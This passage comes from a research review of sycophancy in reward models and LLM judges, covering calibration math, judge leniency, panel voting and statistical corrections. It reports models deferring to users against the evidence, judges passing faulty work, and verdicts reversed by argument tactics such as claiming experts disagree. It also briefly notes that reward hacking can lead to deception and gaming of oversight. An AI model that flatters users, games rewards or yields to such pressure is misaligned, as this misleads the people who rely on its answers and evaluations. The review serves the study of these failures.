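The amplification theory and the results from open models conflict less than their titles suggest. The theory predicts which way agreement will move on a given prompt, and doesn't require it to rise overall. If reward models favour agreement on 30% to 40% of prompts, they favour correction on most of the others. Suppose the gap is 0.5 towards agreement on 35% of prompts and 0.5 towards correction on the other 65%, with a base rate of 40% and β at 2 as before. Average agreement then falls to about 35%, which would look like an improvement on a benchmark that reports only the average, even though agreement rises to 64% on the prompts where the reward model favours it.

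Some of the models also had little room to get worse. SmolLM3 already agreed with the user's opinion 91.8% of the time before preference training, so even a clear bonus for agreement would add only a few points.

Preferences may also have shaped the instruction data. A sizeable part of it came from leading commercial models that had been through preference training, so the smaller models could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge they can't trace this influence. As a first check, they scored a public dataset of human preferences, which activated the sycophantic direction less than either kind of training data did. But one public dataset is weak evidence about the private data behind commercial models. Evaluators can also affect instruction data more directly, because developers use reward models to filter training data, as Fein and colleagues point out.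 A reward model that favors agreement would tend to keep agreeable examples.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* traces the bias to the learned reward, but instruction tuning greatly increased social validation with no reward model scoring the policy. The largest later increase is also hard to attribute to preferences. OLMo 3 gained 11.7 points on the opinion test during its final round of reinforcement learning, after preference training had added only 2.2. The open models have only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so they may be a poor guide to a product like GPT-4o.

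*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reviews some evidence that policies which learn to exploit flawed scores in seemingly harmless ways can go on to worse behavior, including deception and gaming of oversight.

The results from open models mean that removing an agreement bonus won't by itself produce an honest policy, because the policy may have learned to agree before the evaluator scored any responses. But the bonus can still do harm. After instruction tuning, the three models gave up between 51% and 61% of their correct answers under pressure. If this reflects uncertainty on individual questions, rather than always holding firm on about half of them and always giving in on the rest, then the probability p of giving in on each question is near one half. That puts p(1 - p) near its maximum, so the evaluator has about as much influence as it can have, in either direction. Preference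 training cut the share of correct answers given up by more than 5 percentage points in two of the model families and raised it by about 3 in the third.

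## Effects on calibration

An evaluator that rewards agreement can distort a system's confidence as well as its answers. This matters when people act on a confidence level, for instance if a company has someone check every report that the evaluator rates below 80%.

### Calibration against the truth and against people's choices

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Researchers read that confidence either from the model's words or from the probability it assigns to its chosen answer.

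An LLM judge can likewise state the probability that a claim is correct. A reward model only gives scores, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts into the probability that one response beats another. "Beats" can mean either that raters prefer the response or that it is more accurate. Suppose raters pick the confirming sales report over the cautious one in 62 of 100 comparisons, although the cautious report is right. A reward model that predicts a 62% chance that the confirming report beats the cautious one is perfectly calibrated to the raters' choices but badly calibrated to the truth. A developer who checks scores only against people's choices will therefore not notice an agreement bonus. From here on, calibration means calibration to the truth.

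The Brier score measures how good a stated probability is. If an evaluator gives a claim probability p, and the outcome y is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the score is (p - y)², averaged over many claims. Lower is better, and an evaluator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. If the evidence supports a claim with probability q, the expected score is

q(1 - p)² + (1 - q)p² = q(1 - q) + (p - q)²

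The term q(1 - q) is uncertainty that only more evidence can remove. The term (p - q)² is the penalty for stating p when the correct probability is q, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

Many studies report expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence. If 30% of claims are true, an evaluator that gives every claim a 30% chance of being true has an ECE of zero, even though it can't tell true claims from false ones.

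### What a bonus does to a probability

Suppose the analyst claims that the campaign raised sales, and the evidence gives the claim 30% support. The log-odds are ln(0.3/0.7), or -0.85. An evaluator that adds a bonus b for agreeing with the analyst scores the claim as if its probability were

p = 1 / (1 + e^-(ln(q/(1 - q)) + b))

With a bonus of 1.5, the log-odds become 0.65 and the probability becomes 66%. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.21 + 0.36², or about 0.34. The evaluator would have done better by ignoring the data and answering 50%.

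| Support from the evidence | Probability with the bonus | Expected Brier score without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 82% | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 90% | 98% | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The bonus distorts estimates most for uncertain claims and very little for claims that are almost certainly true. An evaluator tested mainly on clear-cut questions could therefore look well calibrated but be far off on the ambiguous ones, which are the ones people usually need help with. The distortion also changes direction with the user's hopes. If a second analyst believes the campaign failed, the same bonus lowers the same 30% to 9%.

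### When a shift towards the user is right

By Bayes' rule, hearing the user assert a claim should change its log-odds as follows:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(P(user asserts it if true) / P(user asserts it if false))

This has the same form as the bonus, so a shift of size b is rational only if b equals the logarithm of how many times more likely this user is to assert the claim when it is true than when it is false. A larger shift is sycophantic because it gives the user's assertion too much weight as evidence, while a smaller shift gives it too little.

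Consider three people who all assert that the campaign worked, when the evidence alone supports it at 30%. The percentages are invented.

| Person | Asserts it if true | Asserts it if false | Ratio | Correct shift | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 5% | 16 | 2.77 | 87% |
| Novice | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.41 | 39% |
| Manager who ordered the campaign | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.05 | 31% |

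A fixed bonus of 1.5 gives all three 66%, which is too low for the expert and much too high for the others. The manager may know as much about advertising as the expert, but would probably announce success either way, so the announcement is weak evidence about sales.

A fixed bonus can still be better than ignoring users. At 30% support, a bonus of 1.5 gives a better expected Brier score than no bonus when the user's ratio is above about 2.1. A developer whose testers are mostly experts might add a bonus, see accuracy improve, and then release the evaluator to novices, for whom the same bonus could reduce accuracy.

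The two probabilities in the ratio must also take into account what the evaluator already knows. If the expert's opinion comes entirely from the sales table that the evaluator has read, it adds almost nothing, however good the expert is. The opinion deserves weight for what the table leaves out, such as a competitor closing its shops that week. Asking the expert for reasons is therefore usually better than guessing how much extra weight the opinion deserves.

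### How models compare with the rational standard

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, applied this idea to language models. They asked each model how likely an outcome was, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't happen, and how likely the outcome was given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives what the last answer should be based on the others, so the test doesn't need a known correct answer and works on moral questions too. They also told the model that either the user or a named third party expected the outcome. The third party serves as a control, since anyone's opinion might carry some information.

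In the main test, all six models shifted further when the user held the opinion than when a third party did. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama, which multiplies the odds by about 1.07 and 3.2 respectively. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 when a third party held the opinion and by only another 0.08 when the user did, so most of its apparent sycophancy would have happened whoever held the opinion.

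Sycophancy generally pushed a model further from Bayes' rule when the model had already updated too much on the evidence, and closer to it when the model had updated too little. Atwell and colleagues reasonably describe the second case as being right for the wrong reason. Their standard has limits, because a model can be consistent with its own probability estimates and still be wrong, and a user may know more than a stranger identified only by a first name.

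The formula also implies that the shift should grow with the user's reliability. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found almost no such growth, which makes the shift close to a fixed bonus. Models agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and describing the user as a beginner or as advanced changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model.

Newer models seem to do better. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models a wrong answer from a source, along with the source's record, such as the percentage of earlier questions it had answered correctly. The models adopted the answer more often as the percentage rose, and when the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, they usually chose the source's. But an unsupported claim still influenced them more when it came from the user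 than from a neutral third party. Some of the difference between the studies may also arise because a numerical track record is clearer than a word like "advanced".

A model can give more weight to reliable sources and still give them too much or too little. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time. Half of these suggestions corrected the model's own mistakes. Opus 5 therefore resists users' suggestions partly because it resists suggestions from any source, and a test that measured only deference to users would overrate it.

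Shapira and colleagues also told the models that a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. This barely changed how far the user's false belief shifted their answers, which points more to the models giving the belief too much weight as evidence than to their trying to please someone. If LLM judges behave the same way, a judge that scores transcripts with no user present could still defer to the opinions in them.

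How far a model should move also depends on how sure it was of its answer. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) estimated this by asking six open models each question 100 times, and GPT-5.4 50 times. They then suggested a new wrong answer. On average, models switched 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the subject, when they had always given the same answer, and 30% to 40% of the time when their answers had varied.

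Guo and colleagues call only the first kind of switching sycophancy. Under Bayes' rule, a judge should yield more when it is unsure. But a judge that gave the user's view a fixed bonus would do the same, so the pattern doesn't show that the yielding is rational. The finding that switching increased with the user's apparent expertise is better evidence that it is.

A model can give the same answer 100 times and still be wrong. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence barely distinguished their correct answers from their incorrect ones, and that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user. An overconfident model should often yield more than its confidence would suggest.

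In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found that the models they tested, including GPT-4o, gave much more weight to advice that opposed their answer than to advice that supported it. This is another departure from the formula, under which agreement and disagreement should move the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions if the adviser is equally reliable in both directions.

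These tests mostly use multiple-choice answers or explicit probabilities, whereas people usually read prose. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured the shift in ordinary text. They wrote prompts about 349 propositions with varying degrees of belief and had LLM judges estimate the probability that each prompt and each response conveyed. For each proposition they fitted

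log-odds in the response = constant + slope × log-odds in the prompt

and multiplied the average slope by 100. They chose propositions on which users were unlikely to know anything the model didn't, and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so the ideal score is close to zero.

In conversation, the current flagship models scored from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. If a user's apparent belief in a claim rises from 50% to 90%, a model with a score of 28 raises its own probability from 30% to about 44%. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, the scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Claude Fable 5 at 19. Models used as judges normally receive instructions too, so a model with a low conversational score may be a less independent judge than that score suggests. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because every model scored 8 to 22 points higher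 on conversational prompts written by one of the two prompt-writing models than on those written by the other.

### How reward models treat doubt

An honest answer to a hopeful analyst often includes some doubt, as the cautious sales report does. A reward model that penalizes expressions of doubt will therefore score the confirming report higher, even if it gives no bonus for agreement.

Fein and colleagues tested how reward models treat hedging by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to answers. A competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last. But all five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at ranking it above a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

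Removing the direction for hedging from each model's internal representation shrank the penalty for hedging in every model, though the same technique works only partly on the agreement bonus. Afterwards, the models preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, as a calibrated evaluator should. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

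In a related experiment, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and checked whether the label a reward model preferred matched its correctness. The table gives the correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in rank and 0 is no relationship. They removed the directions for preferred confidence at half and full strength.

| Reward model | Before | Half removed | Fully removed |
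|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but reduced it by more than half for the two Llama models. The Llama models started out better calibrated, so their preference for high confidence probably contained information about when they were right, which full removal also deleted. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose how much to remove for each model. The best result, 0.39, is a moderate correlation.

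### Calibration after training

Training a policy on scores that penalise doubt encourages it to express less doubt. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that every reward model it tested gave higher scores to responses with high stated confidence, and that models trained with RLHF consistently overstated their confidence.

The reward can also improve calibration. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained three small models on mathematics questions with different rewards. A Qwen model trained with rewards based on the Brier score was well calibrated. Models generally became more overconfident as the reward gave them less incentive to express uncertainty. One model on one dataset was an exception, which the researchers attribute to badly formatted answers.

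Adding even a small reward for agreement spoils the incentive that a Brier reward creates. Suppose the policy receives minus its Brier score, plus c times the probability it gives to the claim that the user believes. Its expected reward is

-q(1 - q) - (p - q)² + cp

which is highest at p = q + c/2. With 30% support and c at 0.2, the policy does best by stating 40%. Its stated confidence is then wrong by design whenever it knows what the user believes, and correct when it doesn't.

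There is little direct evidence on how sycophantic training affects calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model received a reward of +1 for agreeing with the user, -1 for contradicting them and +0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for confident words such as "definitely". Sahoo then compared its calibration on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with that of the original model and a copy trained on correct answers.

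Calibration changed little, although the paper's title suggests it collapsed. The expected calibration error was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the copy trained on correct answers and 0.103 for the sycophantic copy. A difference of 0.006 or more between the sycophantic copy and the original would arise by chance about 38% of the time.

The training may have been too weak to show an effect. Beforehand, the model corrected the user in two of the three training prompts checked, so it produced few agreeing answers for the reward to reinforce. The test also contained no user opinions, although the derivation predicts miscalibration when the user has stated a belief. It measured whether sycophantic training damages confidence on neutral questions, so a model could have learned a large bonus for agreement and still passed.

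In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) asked models to predict how conversations such as negotiations would end, with and without a suggested answer from the user. They did not train the models to agree with the user. When every suggestion was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by 21 to 45 percentage points, but the Brier score of their confidence estimates improved by 0.07 to 0.10.

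The likely reason is that a model that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict. For each mix of right and wrong suggestions, the researchers refitted the conversion from the model's raw confidence to a probability. If accuracy falls from 50% to 15%, the Brier score for stating the average accuracy every time improves from 0.25 to 0.13. Sycophancy can therefore do harm even when calibration is good, because a model can become much less accurate and still estimate its accuracy well. Because Brier scores are hard to interpret, Sicilia and colleagues also report the Brier Skill Score, which measures the improvement over stating the average accuracy every time.

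### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a finished model's probabilities using questions with known answers. It can completely remove a fixed agreement bonus if the developer knows when the bonus applies. For example, if the bonus adds 1.5 to the log-odds of every claim the user has endorsed, it raises a probability of 30% to 66%, and subtracting 1.5 from the log-odds of those claims restores the 30%.

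Sicilia and colleagues developed a method, SyRoUP, that can learn such a correction. The usual approach, Platt scaling, fits the log-odds of being correct as a straight line in the model's raw confidence. SyRoUP lets that line vary with whether the user made a suggestion and how sure the user claimed to be. It helped when users' confidence was informative, meaning that those who claimed to be 80% sure were right 80% of the time. In that case, the Brier Skill Score on conversations rose from -0.55% to 5.01% with confidence taken from the model's token probabilities. When users were right half the time regardless of how sure they claimed to be, the score rose only from -0.14% to 0.19%, and it fell with the two other confidence measures.

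Recalibration that ignores the user's opinion works less well. Suppose an evaluator gives 66% to two equally common kinds of claim. The first kind is true 66% of the time, and the user hasn't endorsed it. The second is true only 30% of the time, but the evaluator raises its score because the user endorses it. Recalibration would give every claim 48%, which is how often the claims are true overall, so the expected calibration error (ECE) would be zero. But the expected Brier score would be 0.25, about the same as giving every claim 50%, compared with 0.22 for an evaluator that could separate the two kinds.

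Sahoo used 200 of the questions to recalibrate all three models with matrix scaling, which adjusts the probabilities of the four answer options together. On the other 800, the sycophantic model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.107 to 0.042, while the copy trained on correct answers reached 0.037. Sahoo treats the gap between them as damage that recalibration couldn't undo. But the original model, which had no sycophantic training, still had an ECE of 0.060 after recalibration, so the gap is weak evidence of lasting damage. The questions also contained no user opinions, so the result doesn't show whether recalibration would work when a user states one.

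Correcting a model's initial probabilities doesn't correct how far it shifts toward a user's opinion. When Atwell and colleagues recalibrated only the initial probabilities, the models' updating errors increased because the later probabilities no longer matched the initial ones. Applying the same correction to the later probabilities reduced the errors. But this correction adds the same amount to the log-odds with and without the user's opinion, so the difference between them stays the same. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the extra shift toward the user's opinion was 0.62 before recalibration and 0.61 after.

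Further training on its own most consistent answers reduced the smallest Llama's extra shift for the user from 1.16 to 0.12. However, the model began to shift much further for third parties, so the user's opinion still moved it by 0.78 in total. Training it on pairs that ranked the more consistent answer higher reduced the total to 0.70.

Recalibration that applies the same increasing function to every score keeps the responses in the same order, so best-of-N sampling still selects the flattering report. If that report carried an accurate "30% likely" label, the analyst would know to doubt it but still wouldn't have the cautious report that the evaluator scored lower. Recalibration also doesn't change a policy already trained on the biased scores, so the policy needs retraining.

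The known answers used for recalibration must also come from a source other than users' approval. If a developer treats thumbs-up ratings as the correct answers, recalibration will fit the evaluator to users' preference for agreement and could restore the bonus it was meant to remove.

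## Effects on the reliability of scores

A score is reliable if it stays the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the order of the responses or the person asking. It is valid if it measures what it is meant to. A judge that passes every report is perfectly reliable, because its verdict never changes, but its scores carry no information about the reports. Leniency of this kind mainly damages validity, whereas deference mainly damages reliability because the score changes with the person asking.

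An evaluation model's overall score can stay stable even when many of its individual verdicts change. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeat the same comparisons. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Most of these changes cancelled out in the total. The overall score is reliable enough for ranking two models, but a single verdict is not reliable enough for an analyst who has one report judged once.

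Changing the judge model can have a larger effect. *FIGS* (2026) reran the SycEval test of sycophancy on 400 questions and had two models grade the same answers under the same instructions. GPT-4o flagged 93 answers as sycophantic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash flagged 40.

### Judges that pass bad work

For a judge that passes or fails outputs, sensitivity is the share of good outputs it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs it fails. A lenient judge has high sensitivity and low specificity. Most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested fit this pattern, with sensitivity above 96% and specificity below 25%.

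In the study, 14 language models each wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged one another's feedback as valid or invalid. Experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the researchers checked the verdicts on that feedback against the experts' labels.

Overall accuracy hides the low specificity because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid. A developer who picked the most accurate judge would therefore get one that finds almost no faults. A judge with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% would be right about 91% of the time, while one that accepted every comment would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest specificity, 53.5%, but a sensitivity of only 83.8%, so it would be right about 82% of the time.

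A better summary is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.37, and the judge with 96% sensitivity and 25% specificity scores 0.21. *Judging the Judges* (2024) uses a simple model of leniency in which a judge applies the criteria some of the time and otherwise passes work at a fixed rate regardless of quality. Under this model, J is the share of the time that the judge applies the criteria. A judge with a J of 0.21 behaves as if it applied the criteria to about one comment in five and passed about 95% of the rest regardless of quality.

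Jain and colleagues studied one task, with models that are now old, and some LLM graders do better. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026) used 171 combinations of models and settings to grade a computer vision exam taken by 570 students. The best combination differed from the human marks by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while two human graders differed from each other by 2.61.

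The study also tested whether telling models to grade strictly would correct their leniency. A short instruction to do so pushed 14 of 17 open-weight models at least 8 points away from the human marks, and three of those 14 stopped grading altogether. The leading closed models from three companies also shifted, but stayed within an acceptable range. Light training on about 3,900 graded examples nearly removed sensitivity to the instruction in five small open models, so examples of correct marking seem to work better than an instruction to be strict.

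Leniency also varies between judges with identical instructions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) describes a conference where three models reviewed every paper, and a paper needed an average score of 4.0 to advance. GPT-5's scores averaged 2.30, Claude 4 Sonnet's 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.23. The organisers had tuned the instructions to maximise the correlation with human scores. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of leniency, because adding two points to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

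Sometimes scores are unreliable because of how a developer connects the judge to the rest of the system. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined their company's deployed agent for ordering food and drink. Its automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge behind the gate noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so these notes had no effect.

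### What leniency does to a comparison

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40. These figures are invented, as are the others in this example. The share of outputs that it passes is

apparent pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 - true rate) × (1 - specificity)

System A writes good sales reports 60% of the time and system B 70% of the time. Their apparent pass rates are

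A: 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 81%

B: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 84.5%

Both systems look better than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from 10 points to 3.5 because each measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the judge's J, here 0.35. A system that never wrote a good report would still pass 60% of the time, and one that wrote only good reports would pass 95% of the time, so all possible scores fall within a range of 35 points.

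Smaller gaps need more data. The number of outputs required from each system is proportional to

(pA(1 - pA) + pB(1 - pB)) / (pA - pB)²

where pA and pB are the pass rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a perfect judge would need about 350 outputs from each system. The lenient judge would need about 1,825, or roughly five times as many. With 350, a developer would probably conclude that the systems are equally good. Many published comparisons give readers no way to notice such a problem. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

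Leniency doesn't inflate every score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that an imperfect judge overrates weak systems and underrates strong ones. The judge in this example underrates a system when more than about 92% of its outputs are actually good, because the good outputs it wrongly fails then outnumber the bad ones it wrongly passes.

### Correcting the score

A developer who knows the judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate. The result is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges:

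true rate = (apparent rate + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1)

For system A, this gives (0.81 + 0.40 - 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 - 1) = 0.21 / 0.35, which is the true 60%.

The correction is often small when the judge is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with 87.1% sensitivity and 96.8% specificity to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. Where the judge had found about 20% of pairs similar, the correction changed the figure by less than one percentage point. It had a larger effect on the rarer kinds of match, since the formula reduces a raw rate of 5% to about 2%.

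With a poor judge or too few labels, the correction can produce meaningless results. The denominator is J, so a small J magnifies any error in the numerator. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The formula also can't correct the scores of a judge that passes everything, like the food-ordering gate, because such a judge's J is 0.

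The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every system. Suppose it is lenient only towards A, with a specificity of 0.40 for A's bad reports and 0.80 for B's. B's apparent pass rate is then 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 72.5%. A, the worse system, leads by 8.5 points, and more data would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
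| True pass rate | 60% | 70% |
| Judge's specificity | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Apparent pass rate | 81% | 72.5% |
| Corrected with A's specificity for both | 60% | 36% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 60% | 70% |

If the developer measures specificity on A's reports alone and uses that value for both systems, the correction widens A's false lead from 8.5 points to 24.

An agreement bonus would cause this kind of uneven leniency. If A tends to confirm what the analyst hopes and B doesn't, the bonus lifts A's bad reports over the pass mark but not B's, so A ranks higher because it flatters more.

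Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in real data where a judge reversed the ranking of two models. On biology questions, a Gemma model was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than a Qwen model, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded a tie. The judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting each model's score with its own error rates removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 ahead. Neither model was flattering anyone, so uneven error rates can evidently arise without an agreement bonus.

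### Why more judges don't cancel a shared bias

Adding more judges and taking a vote, a common response to an unreliable judge, can make the results more lenient. Voting removes errors that point in different directions, but lenient judges err in the same direction. If nine judges each pass 60% of bad reports, and their errors are independent, a majority vote passes 73% of them, because voting amplifies whatever most judges do.

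The student feedback data fit this. A majority vote of the 14 judges had a specificity of only 19.2%. Jain and colleagues raised specificity to 30.9% and kept sensitivity at 95.5% with a minority veto, which rejected a comment if at least four judges called it invalid. No voting rule could go much further without rejecting good comments too, because all 14 judges had missed the same 26% of the invalid ones.

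Errors are also far from independent, even between models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. If the average correlation between judges' errors is c, then k judges are worth

k / (1 + (k - 1)c)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2, and adding any number of similar models could never bring the total above 2.6. On one dataset the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

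Panels can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge at checking product labels. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt for a model already on the panel. A panel works best when its members have different faults. If training on similar preference data made them all favor agreement, the vote will preserve that bias.

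### What a small human-labelled sample can repair

Human labels can add a judgement whose errors differ from those of the voting judges. Jain and colleagues fitted a regression that estimated each judge's sensitivity and specificity along with each system's true rate, using expert labels for some of the systems as an anchor. With no labels, its largest error averaged 15.8 points. Labels for one system were enough to match the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced the error to 1.2 points. Labelling five of the six systems, with roughly 900 to 1,200 comments each, still took about 200 hours. The method also assumes that a judge treats every system alike, an assumption that failed in Fiedler's biology data.

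Labels from the system under test avoid that problem, but the judge may then add little. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example grades 1,000 of A's reports, and people label a separate random sample of 200. The labels alone would put A's true rate at 60%, plus or minus about 7 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with error rates from those same labels, would also give 60%, but the margin would widen to about 16 points because the correction divides by 0.35, which nearly triples the noise.

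A method called PPI++ avoids this loss. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the unlabelled reports and its average on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse. In this example PPI++ would narrow the margin from about 7 points to about 6, so a thousand verdicts from a very lenient judge help only as much as a few dozen more human labels would. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it was the only method that correctly showed Gemma ahead with any confidence, although it overstated the lead at about 15 points.

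None of these methods corrects individual verdicts. Of every 100 reports from system A, the judge passes 81, of which 24 are bad. A developer can use a labelled sample to estimate that about 24 are bad, but not to identify which ones. The correction therefore helps someone who wants a pass rate, but not an analyst deciding whether to trust a particular report or a developer who plans to train on the reports that passed.

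### Judges that people can argue with

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi measured how much more readily models yield to an argument when a user makes it than when they assess the same argument as judges. They had eight models answer multiple-choice questions from five datasets and give their reasoning. They then paired each answer with a conflicting one from another model, choosing pairs so that the original answer was right about half the time.

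In the judge condition, the model received the question and both answers in one prompt and picked the more accurate answer. In the other conditions, it received the conflicting answer in a follow-up message. The table shows how often the eight models adopted the conflicting answer, on average.

| How the conflicting answer arrived | Adopted overall | When the original was right | When the original was wrong |
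|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side, model as judge | 43.6% | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1% | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Follow-up asking the model to assess a bare answer | 24.1% | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is..." | 53.8% | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be..." | 84.5% | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Seven of the eight models yielded more often to a fully reasoned argument when it came as a follow-up than when it was shown side by side with the original answer. GPT-4o mini did the reverse. The most effective challenge, "The answer should be...", gave no reasoning and made models abandon three quarters of their correct answers. A neutral request to assess the same answer, also without reasoning, made them abandon about a sixth.

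Side-by-side judging gave the best balance of corrections over new errors, but only by a small margin. On evenly split pairs, the models would end up right about 62% of the time as judges and 61% of the time after a full rebuttal. The follow-up made the models much more likely to change their answers, but not much worse at choosing between answers. The questions were hard ones on which strong models disagreed, and the follow-ups challenged the models' own exam answers rather than their verdicts on someone else's work.

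In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini choose the better of two responses to each of 100 prompts. Repeating the question changed 1% of verdicts, and neutrally asking the judge to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the response the judge had rejected changed 49%. The most effective tactic was claiming that experts disagreed, which changed 74%.

Of the reversals that could be checked against human preferences, 64% were for the worse. The judges were slightly more likely to reverse a wrong verdict (54%) than a right one (45%). But about two thirds of their original verdicts were right, so arguing with the judges made them less accurate overall.

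In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which response to argue for regardless of the first verdict. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges moved towards the favoured response no more than they did when neutrally asked to reconsider. This is hard to reconcile with the first test, because about half of these arguments should have opposed the verdict, and if half of those had succeeded, verdicts would have shifted clearly towards the favoured response. The 49% may therefore depend heavily on wording or on the sample. It still seems safe to conclude that challenging these judges makes their verdicts less stable in a way that simply asking again doesn't.

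*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, covers nine newer models and 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether an AI wrote it. Trivial changes, such as adding random characters to the instructions, altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Repeatedly claiming that three independent reviewers disagreed altered 19% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the task. A second model that adapted its arguments over ten turns altered 62% to 91%. Where correct labels existed, most changes were away from them. The researchers had picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so the rates are probably lower for ordinary items.

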